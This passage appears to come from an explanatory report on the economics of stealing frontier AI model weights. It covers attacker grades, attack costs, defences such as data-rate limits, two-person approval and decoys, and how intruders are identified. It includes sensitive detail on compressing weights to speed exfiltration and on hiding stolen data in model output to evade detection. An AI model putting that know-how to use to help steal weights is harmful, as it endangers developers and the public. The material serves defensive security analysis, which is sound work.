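| 1 | Amateurs | No separation yet |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
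| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Encryption between compartments |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works in more than one top compartment |

The reasoning is that a company can't protect every conversation, but it can limit how many people know enough to give away a complete method. This slows research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Level 5 also involves travel restrictions and on-site housing. RAND claims only that Level 5 could "plausibly" stop the strongest attackers.

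The evidence behind these levels is the judgement of twenty specialists, who disagreed about whether the costs of the higher levels were justified. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than how much secrecy would slow the work.

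### Making the prize smaller

One way to reduce the value of a theft is to keep few highly capable models and store them only briefly. This is easiest before release, when a company can keep experimental versions in one place and delete them once nobody needs them. *CloakLM* points out that a model in public use runs unchanged through millions of requests, often on rented hardware in shared data centres, so the company can't keep it in one place or delete it after a week.

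Developers can also make a stolen copy depend on something the thief lacks. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that enforces protections on the weights, which could make the files useless on other machines. A simpler option is to store the weights separately from the software that helps the model use tools and work through long tasks. A thief would then have to steal both or rebuild the missing part. Judging by the worked example, even a few months of rebuilding would probably be expensive.

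It is harder to hide what a thief would gain, because companies have to tell customers and investors how good their models are. They can more easily stay quiet about unreleased models and recent research methods. RAND's fourth security level includes planting false information to trace leaks. False information might also lower the value of real secrets, since a thief would have to spend computing power testing anything that seemed fake.

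The difficult case is a model that a company withholds from release because of its dangerous abilities. A thief then has no legal alternative to stealing it, because nobody can rent the model or distil it through a public interface. If the company explains why it is withholding the model, it also tells every intelligence service what the model can do. Staying silent would avoid this, but the people who need to prepare for such abilities would get no warning.

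Withholding a model makes it easier to guard, because it can stay on fewer machines and fewer people need access to it. But it can also make the model more valuable to steal, so the defender benefits only if the chance of theft falls enough to outweigh the higher value. If withholding makes a model three times as valuable to a state, the company has to cut the chance of a successful theft by two-thirds just to keep the expected gain from an attack the same. A company that withholds a model but guards it like its other models makes an attack more attractive.

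A stolen model's extra value over open models is temporary, at least for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models lag closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. An early theft takes that time away from defenders, so the company needs its strictest protection in the first months after training.

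## What it costs to break in

The value of a stolen model limits what a sensible thief would spend on stealing it. The amount the thief has to spend is C in the attacker's calculation. In the invented examples, C is $1 million for the criminal group and $50 million for the state service. Real figures are scarce and inconsistent. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the highest published cost estimates for offensive operations are about a million times the lowest. "Cyberattack" covers everything from using a stolen password to wrecking a nuclear plant, and estimates also differ in what they count.

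### What the attacker pays for

Attackers usually start with reconnaissance, learning which systems, suppliers and employees the target depends on. They then need access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a cooperative employee. They often have to widen that access, because the first machine they reach rarely holds what they want. Then they have to find the files, move them out of a network the company may be monitoring, and remove traces that would help investigators.

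Much of the cost of breaking in comes from work that leads nowhere. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, a reply to a critic of her research on cyber conflict, Slayton (2017) points out that false starts are part of the cost, but successful intruders rarely reveal them. She once asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber-defence exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. The organisers did not count, because recording each attempt would have distracted the participants.

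Secrecy can cost more than access. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010, was designed by the United States and Israel so that its damage would look like unreliable equipment. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the industrial-security consultant Ralph Langner, who estimated that well over half the development cost went on hiding the attack. Part of that money paid for a working copy of an Iranian centrifuge cascade. Someone who copies files needs no such replica for rehearsal, so secrecy should be a smaller share of the cost. It still matters to an intruder who wants to keep access for a year and copy each new model.

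Attackers also risk losing a zero-day each time they use it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how to protect models from thieves, gives the example of a Chrome flaw that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If each use carries a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the expected cost is $50,000 per use. Against a company that monitors its network well, the chance might be 60%, which would raise the expected cost to $300,000.

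This wear and tear can be a large part of what a state pays. States build tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, and RAND warns that one more operation therefore costs far less than developing the capability. An estimate that charges the whole $500,000 to a single break-in overstates how much the defender has made a state spend.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts operations into five grades of operational capacity, based on the resources an attacker can put into a single operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to a model's weights. The last column of the table shows how many of these vectors RAND gives at least a 60% chance of success at each grade.

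| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Vectors with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attempt by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 13 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 | A year | $10 million | 18 |
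| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 29 |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they are also in OC3 because they start with access and defending against either group takes about the same investment.

The budgets assume that stronger attackers already own many of the tools they need. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover a specialist's salary in a rich country and leave almost nothing for tools. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. A hundred would cost up to $1 billion, and the US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A leading state can therefore afford an OC4 operation against every frontier developer, but it has to choose its OC5 targets carefully.

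Four of the 38 vectors show how the odds change with the attacker's grade:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a chosen candidate hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

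Moving from OC2 to OC3 multiplies the budget by 100 and adds eleven attack vectors to the list of likely ones, while moving from OC3 to OC4 adds only five. The most capable states gain the most in operations that need people on the ground, such as placing an agent in a job or getting past a building's access controls.

RAND counts a vector as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so these percentages are not the odds of stealing a model. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed about 34% of the time. The percentages also assume an average technology company with only basic protection, so attacks on a well-defended developer should succeed less often. But an attacker who fails with one vector can try another.

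The figures are expert estimates. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and 6 were government security specialists. It asked experts for scores, showed them the tentative results for correction, and held workshops where they could debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The published scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded any claim that an attack was infeasible if real cases contradicted it.

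The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that are hardest to stop. RAND thinks the scores may be too low, because many national-security experts said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Stealing algorithmic insights may be easier than stealing model weights. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could feasibly attack through the software supply chain, meaning the outside code a developer builds on. The 2024 table gives amateurs at most a 20% chance of succeeding with such attacks. This gap fits the idea that insights are exposed in more places than weights, but the two studies used different experts and collected scores differently, so it doesn't prove that these attacks have become easier.

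### What advertised prices show

Some of the things attackers pay for have public prices. Brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them, then resell them, mainly to governments. In 2019, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a set of flaws that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2024, its competitor Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for flaws that could break into an iPhone.

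Brokers' advertised offers for software flaws are a poor guide to the cost of attacking an AI developer. They are what a broker says it will pay for the best exploits, so most sellers get less and the final customer presumably pays more. A broker may also advertise a high price to attract attention. Phone exploits are expensive partly because governments want to read people's messages, and an attacker may not need to break into a phone to reach a developer's files. The offers do suggest that flaws in well-defended products are expensive, which gives attackers a reason to look for another way in.

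Stolen access can be cheap. In 2021, hackers paid $10 for stolen login data that got them into an internal Slack channel at the games company Electronic Arts. They still had to deceive the company's IT support staff before they could steal source code. Hardware can be cheap too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its user full remote control of a device, though someone has to get the cable to the right machine.

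Of the ways to break in, bribery has the widest gap between the price offered and the attacker's full cost. In 2020, a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man. The offer shows how much the people behind the plan were willing to pay, but not that $1 million is enough to bribe a Tesla employee. An attacker also has to find someone who might accept, and each refusal can expose the whole operation.

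### Stuxnet and the cost of people

Stuxnet is one of the few cyber operations whose total cost anyone has tried to estimate. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton used it to test the common belief that attacking is cheap and defending expensive. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defence. She calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says she made them largely to show how uncertain they are.

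The largest expense in the Stuxnet attack was intelligence. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) explains that the attackers needed to know exactly how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and that engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. Getting it took spies as well as hackers. The main cost on both sides was skilled labour, including hackers who could find and use zero-days and nuclear engineers who understood enrichment. Even at $1 million each, a handful of zero-days would have been a small part of the total.

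Stealing an AI developer's weights should cost much less than sabotaging a centrifuge. The weights are information already stored on a computer, and Slayton considers breaking into information systems easy and fairly cheap compared with causing physical damage. Her figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The lesson about labour applies more directly, because a thief who reaches a developer's network still has to understand unfamiliar systems, recognise the valuable files and avoid mistakes. A well-organised team can do this for less than a poorly organised one with the same tools.

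The same case shows why a high cost may not deter a state. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so cost was probably not their leaders' main concern. Despite its high cost, Stuxnet set the programme back by less than three months.

### The cheapest way in

Attackers can choose the cheapest route into a company, so they don't have to pay the average price of getting in. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by what it costs to break into it. He hoped this would let customers compare products, which would give software makers a commercial reason to improve security.

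If each route into a company consists of several steps, the cost to break is

C = the lowest total, over all routes, of the costs of the steps on that route

Suppose a direct attack on a developer would cost $2 million, bribing an employee $1 million and entering through a supplier $300,000. The cost to break is the cost of the cheapest route, $300,000, and it stays the same if the developer doubles the cost of a direct attack to $4 million. If the developer instead makes the supplier route ten times as expensive, bribery becomes the cheapest route and the cost to break rises only to $1 million. Routes also differ in their chance of success and the attacker's risk of being caught, so the cheapest one isn't always the attacker's best choice. But because attackers can choose their route, Cathedral could get into Anthropic's systems through third-party business software, however well Anthropic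 guarded its models.

A company can test how much it costs to break into its software by offering rewards for flaws and treating the market's response as a measurement, as Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Economics of Software Security*. If someone claims a $10,000 reward, the flaw was probably worth finding at that price. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the flaws may be expensive to find or the people who know of them may have better offers.

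The cost of each attack also depends on how many victims share the same flaw. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2016) examines thieves who use one flaw to attack many organisations that run the same software. A flaw that costs $500,000 to find adds only $50,000 to the cost of each attack if the thief can use it on ten companies. If the second victim notices and warns the others, the cost rises to $250,000 per victim. Schechter and Smith conclude that organisations can protect themselves by helping to protect one another. AI developers that share suppliers have a direct interest in such warnings.

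### How AI changes the bill

AI has made it much cheaper to search for software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. One of the flaws was 27 years old. The run that found it cost under $50, but the total is the better measure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build a tool that works reliably against a real target.

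AI can also carry out more of the attack. AISI tested the same model that month on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. However, the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The test therefore left out much of the effort needed to stay hidden.

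The bill of under $3,000 for AI usage in Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI also leaves out the researchers' labour. If the three of them each worked three days at $1,000 a day, their labour cost $9,000, bringing the total to about $12,000. That is close to RAND's budget for OC2, though the researchers were probably more skilled than that grade implies. They meant to report what they found, so they didn't have to hide for months or cover their tracks, and they didn't steal any weights.

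AI should lower some costs much more than others. The largest reductions should come in reconnaissance, finding flaws, writing software and reading stolen documents, which are largely work with text and code. AI doesn't make employees much cheaper to bribe, and someone still has to enter a building or plant a device. The cost of staying hidden could rise or fall, since a program that tries thousands of approaches may leave more traces than a patient human. Attackers still have to move the same amount of data, and frontier weights run to terabytes. Lohn reviews the arguments about attack and defence and likewise concludes that AI will improve some aspects, hinder others and leave some unchanged.

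Good AI tools would probably help attackers in the middle of RAND's scale the most. Eleven attack vectors become likely to succeed between OC2 (a capable individual) and OC3 (a ten-person syndicate). Eight of them mainly involve software or passwords, and the other three are bribery, extortion and planting portable devices. An individual with these tools might therefore manage much of what used to take a syndicate. The top state services would mainly save money and staff time.

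When flaws are cheap, an attacker also loses less if a defender exposes one. If a replacement costs $20,000 instead of $500,000, a 60% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $12,000 rather than $300,000. But stockpiling secret flaws becomes a worse investment, because software makers using the same models may find and fix them before the attacker needs them.

Defenders can make the same savings. Slayton describes attack and defence as a race to find flaws scattered at random through a system. If the defender has fixed 90% of the flaws that an attacker could discover, each one the attacker discovers has a 10% chance of still working. If AI lets the attacker discover ten for the same money, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The defender would have to fix about 99% of the flaws to bring that back down to 10%.

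The calculation assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. The defender also has complete access to its own systems, while an outside attacker sees only part of them. A fix for widely used software protects every company that installs it, but the attacker has to pay for a new flaw.

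AI saves defenders less on the work that comes after finding a flaw. People usually have to confirm that the flaw is real, test the fix and install it without breaking anything else. RAND's table suggests that companies were already struggling with this in 2024, since it gives even an amateur a 40–60% chance of some success in exploiting flaws for which a fix exists.

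## How defenders raise the cost, and who pays for it

Besides fixing software flaws, a developer can make theft harder by arranging its systems so that an intruder who gets in can't reach the weights, or needs so long to copy them that someone notices. Some of these measures raise the cost of an attack and others lower its chance of success. Against a state, lowering the chance of success matters more, since doubling the cost barely changed the expected gain of the hypothetical state service.

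### People with access

An attacker can bribe, blackmail or deceive anyone who can copy the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for an attacker in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63% if 1,000 people have access and 3% if 30 people have access.

If two people have to approve any copying, the thief needs two accomplices. The chance of finding two is still 26% among 1,000 people but only 0.04% among 30, so requiring two approvals works much better when combined with a smaller group. These figures assume the second person actually checks the request. A colleague who approves everything adds no protection, and an attacker may fool him without recruiting him.

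Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Most researchers need to use a model but not to copy it, so RAND recommends software that lets them work with the weights but makes it hard to take the files. This only helps if the company also controls every other copy, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

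Vetting lowers the chance that any one person will betray the company. RAND's higher security levels add occasional tests of employees' integrity and background checks on investors. But hiring laws limit how closely a company can examine applicants, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by the director of the nonprofit Palisade Research, who had worked on Anthropic's security team. He suggested that governments could help, since they have more experience screening people and catching spies.

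### Hardware that guards the weights

Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the hardware, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

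A tamper-resistant module would go further by sealing the weights in a device that lets users run the model but not read its files. Many phones already have a security chip that works this way and protects its secrets even if someone breaks into the rest of the phone. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 specialists ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among AI security measures. Neither was among the six they considered most cost-effective.

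### How long a thief has to stay hidden

Weights are unusually large for something worth stealing, and a developer can exploit this by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. The time a thief needs is

T = size of the weights / permitted rate

If a theft takes T days and the defender has a chance d of noticing it on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − d)ᵀ.

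If a model is 3.6 terabytes and the chance of detection is 1% per day, a thief who can move 100 gigabytes a day needs 36 days and has a 70% chance of finishing. At 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 360 days and has a 2.7% chance of success. Even a successful theft would be too late in the earlier example, where free models caught up in seven months.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and called them experimental. It hopes to eventually lower them until stealing weights unnoticed is very difficult, even for someone who has broken into much of its network. The limits also forced the company to work out where its data was flowing. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

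A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. A company that compresses a model needs it to keep working well, but a thief can accept damage and repair it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

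Sixteenfold compression would cut the 360-day theft to 22.5 days and raise its chance of success from 2.7% to 80%. To undo this, the defender would have to make the limit sixteen times as strict or raise the daily chance of detection from 1% to about 15%.

It is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell much more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, but that model received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

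Their results also show that the permitted rate depends on what the model produces. They consider a thief who hides stolen data in the model's normal output and faces a 0.1% daily chance of detection. On their assumptions, a model of GPT-4's estimated size would take about 6,000 days to steal if it produced only text, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If it also produced images, these times would fall to 118 days and 4 days. A developer can therefore slow theft considerably by keeping the weights on machines that send out only text and producing images, sound and video elsewhere. Training the model to resist compression helped much less, adding 3–10% to the compressed size.

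None of this slows down an insider who can walk out with a storage device. The calculation also treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, although a thief who moves more data per day is presumably easier to notice.

### Decoys and bounties

Decoys can make a theft take longer. Suppose a company stores nine convincing fakes alongside the real weights. A thief who can't tell them apart has to copy an average of 5.5 sets to get the real one, which takes about four months instead of 22.5 days. The company's staff have no reason to open a fake, so anyone who does sets off an alarm. But a thief who can see which files the company's servers load will know which ones are real. Anthropic says it uses decoys but doesn't describe them.

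A bounty pays outsiders to report flaws so that the company can fix them before an attacker uses them. It can be less than a criminal or a broker would pay, because reporting a flaw is legal and brings publicity. Hacktron's reward from OpenAI was tiny compared with brokers' offers for the best phone exploits. But participants can only find flaws in what they are allowed to test, so bounties are unlikely to reveal whether an employee would take a bribe.

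### RAND's five security levels

RAND combines these measures into five levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the grade with the same number. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, encrypted weights, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, outside security reviews, bounties |
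| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software, approval by several people, decoys, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing, data limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

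An attacker has to get through every layer, so the more layers there are, the weaker each can be. The invented state service stops attacking when its chance of success falls below 3.4%. To deter it, each of two independent layers would have to stop 82% of attempts. With four layers, each would have to stop 57%, and with eight only 35%. Mediocre defences can therefore add up to a strong one, but only if they fail independently, which they don't if one administrator can switch them all off.

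RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable checklist, but the upper two are closer to a proposal.

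### What developers claim

The Palisade director guessed in his 2024 talk that most AI developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a standard called ASL-3. The company said it had added more than 100 security controls for the standard and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

ASL-3 requires less protection than SL3, despite the shared number. Anthropic's standard covers attacks by organised criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes the people best placed to steal a model, insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

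*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short even of this standard, which is set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Part of the disagreement is about which attackers the standard covers. Outsiders can't easily settle whether Anthropic meets it, since they can't inspect the controls.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's security must now protect against insiders. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the security level to reach. This recommendation does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

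The company's risk report from August 2026 gives some evidence of how the controls work in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained a security incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or customer data. This is a good response time, but it doesn't measure how quickly the company notices an intruder. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's admission that offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

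The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the less guarded parts of these companies are still weak. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI cost only slightly more than the attacks SL2 is meant to withstand. It reached code rather than weights, but it is still evidence against the idea that the whole company was far above SL2.

### Where the attackers go instead

An attacker who finds one target too difficult may choose another, which criminologists call displacement. For an AI developer, the most likely alternatives are its suppliers and contractors. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose designs had cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others.

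The October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks, which led to an attack on Cursor's users, show that attackers also exploit weak links between AI companies. Nobody knows whether the intruders had first considered a better-defended target, so the break-ins don't prove displacement.

Developers can respond by setting rules for their partners. Anthropic requires outside companies that run its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. It has much less influence over rival developers. Suppose five companies have similar frontier models, and stealing one costs $100 million at four of them but $10 million at the fifth. A state that would accept any of these models will attack the fifth company and spend $10 million. The other four have protected their own secrets but done little to keep a similar model out of the state's hands.

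### What security costs the developer

The first two levels mostly consist of ordinary good practice, but the higher ones slow people down. At SL4, RAND expects significantly more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at the levels below. At SL5, security takes priority even over keeping the service running, so engineers might not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault. The experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture.

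A company might refuse strict security because it slows research. If the slowdown is 10%, the developer loses about five weeks of progress a year. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, that loss is worth accepting only if the security reduces the yearly chance of theft by about 17 percentage points or more. Few companies will believe their risk is high enough for such a reduction, particularly if the likely thief is an intelligence service that won't compete for their customers.

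Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a company's safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, which keeps the staff informed but gives a spy many possible sources. A company that wants to deter attackers still has to reveal something about its defenses. It could reasonably announce that it limits the rate of outgoing data but keep the exact limit secret.

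### Why companies spend too little

A standard economic model of how much a company should spend on security comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). If a breach would cost the company L, and the chance of a breach without further spending is v, the expected loss is vL. Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

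In one version of the model, spending z lowers the chance of a breach to v·e^(−kz), where k describes how effective the money is. The best amount to spend is

z = ln(kvL) / k

The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e, and is often lower. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for another broad family of assumptions, though it doesn't hold for every set of assumptions.

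The calculation counts only the company's own loss. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, an expected loss of $200 million. If the 37% ceiling applies exactly, the company spends $74 million and reduces the chance to 7.4%. Now suppose the stolen model would also do $4 billion of harm to other people. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is $192 million, which reduces the chance to 1.5%. The company has no financial reason to spend the extra $118 million unless someone makes it pay for the harm to others.

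The model also assumes that attackers keep attacking however good the defence is. But the invented state service would give up once its chance of success fell below 3.4%. Reducing the chance to that level would cost the company about $130 million, which is $57 million more than it would otherwise spend. The extra spending would eliminate a remaining expected loss of $74 million, so it would be worthwhile even if the company counted only its own losses. Deterrence can therefore justify spending well above the 37% ceiling. This works only if the attacker knows how good the defence is and no other attacker has a lower break-even point.

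Competition discourages AI companies from spending heavily on security. The speaker in the 2024 talk guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that the estimate was uncertain. A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that didn't, and its customers would see little difference in the product.

### Rules, public money and shared intelligence

In a 2025 RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry groups created these systems because they thought market forces wouldn't produce enough security. The systems worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a way to enforce it.

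Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI developers:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

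These ratings are judgements based on interviews and other industries, but the pattern is plausible because a voluntary scheme that demands too much will lose its members. Only the first approach would cover every developer of high-risk models, including the one with the weakest security. Mitch and colleagues also consider it the most likely to produce defences against states. Their version would include inspections, break-in tests by the government, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties that could extend to suspending a company's operations.

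Audits have an advantage over fines for stolen weights because an inspector can penalise weak security before anyone steals anything. Making the company in the example pay for the other $4 billion of damage would, in theory, lead it to spend the right amount on security. But the company may never find out about a theft, and expecting a fine gives it a reason not to look very hard. A duty to report thefts would still help, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed legislation that would classify the theft of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

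Joint public funding is a better fit for technology that every developer needs but none wants to pay for alone. A tamper-resistant module is a good candidate, since one successful design could protect several companies. *AI Security Priorities* ranks partnerships for joint investment sixth in importance. Some of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked for bias. Even if public money makes the module free, a company that uses it still has to accept slower research.

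Sharing intelligence costs less and interferes less with research. The same specialists ranked it second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. An intelligence agency may know which companies a foreign service is targeting, and could add this to the warnings developers give one another. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes a centre where American developers and security agencies would exchange such warnings. It mainly addresses attackers who secretly alter a model, but the centre could help equally against theft.

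They also want government hackers to test developers' defences. This would help with the upper security levels, where the experts disagree about what works and commercial testers can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. Passing such a test would be better evidence of security than a checklist. If the hackers got in, the developer would learn what to fix, but the government would also know how to break in.

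## Identifying the intruder

An intruder who gets past a company's defences still leaves traces. If those traces lead to a name, the attacker may face a penalty, so good evidence raises q, the chance of identification in the attacker's calculation. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rejecting the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail to. It concludes that attribution is "what states make of it". A government that puts more time, money and political effort into a case will usually be surer of the answer.

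### From traces to a name

Investigators usually start with technical evidence of how the intruder got in and what they did. They look for server addresses, known malicious programs and familiar habits. Attackers reuse servers and code to save effort, so a trace from one break-in can link it to another. For example, researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's makers had also written a program called Duqu, because the two shared rare pieces of code. An intruder's working hours can also help identify them. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, it noted that activity on their control servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai.

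Intruders can easily fake their working hours and language, but their mistakes are often more revealing. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on the anonymising service Tor before logging in to a chat system that the FBI was watching, which exposed his real internet address.

Analysts then ask what kind of organisation could have carried out the whole operation. Stuxnet, for example, required more knowledge and testing than criminal gangs and most governments could manage. At an AI developer, an intruder who goes straight to an obscure storage system may have had help from an insider.

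The strategic question is who wanted the attack and why. It depends most on judgement, so prejudice does the most damage here. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the order. An American developer that loses its weights could blame China just as hastily. When the stakes are high enough, a separate team can analyse the evidence again from the beginning.

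Investigators who have traced an attack to a server still need to find out who was using it and who gave that person the order. The security firm CrowdStrike did all of this in 2014. It used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, then found his photo album online. Details in the pictures led to a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese army unit. In other cases, investigators don't establish who gave the order. Many people blamed Russia for the 2007 attack on Estonia's internet, but the only person held responsible was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity, who paid a fine. Lohn adds that some criminal groups include state hackers who moonlight, so investigators who name the right person may still be wrong about who that person was working for.

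Governments have an advantage in identifying intruders because they can use evidence from outside the victim's network. In 1998, intruders stole files from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI developer can't gather this kind of evidence by itself, so even after it traces an attack to a machine, it will often need a government's help to identify the sponsor.

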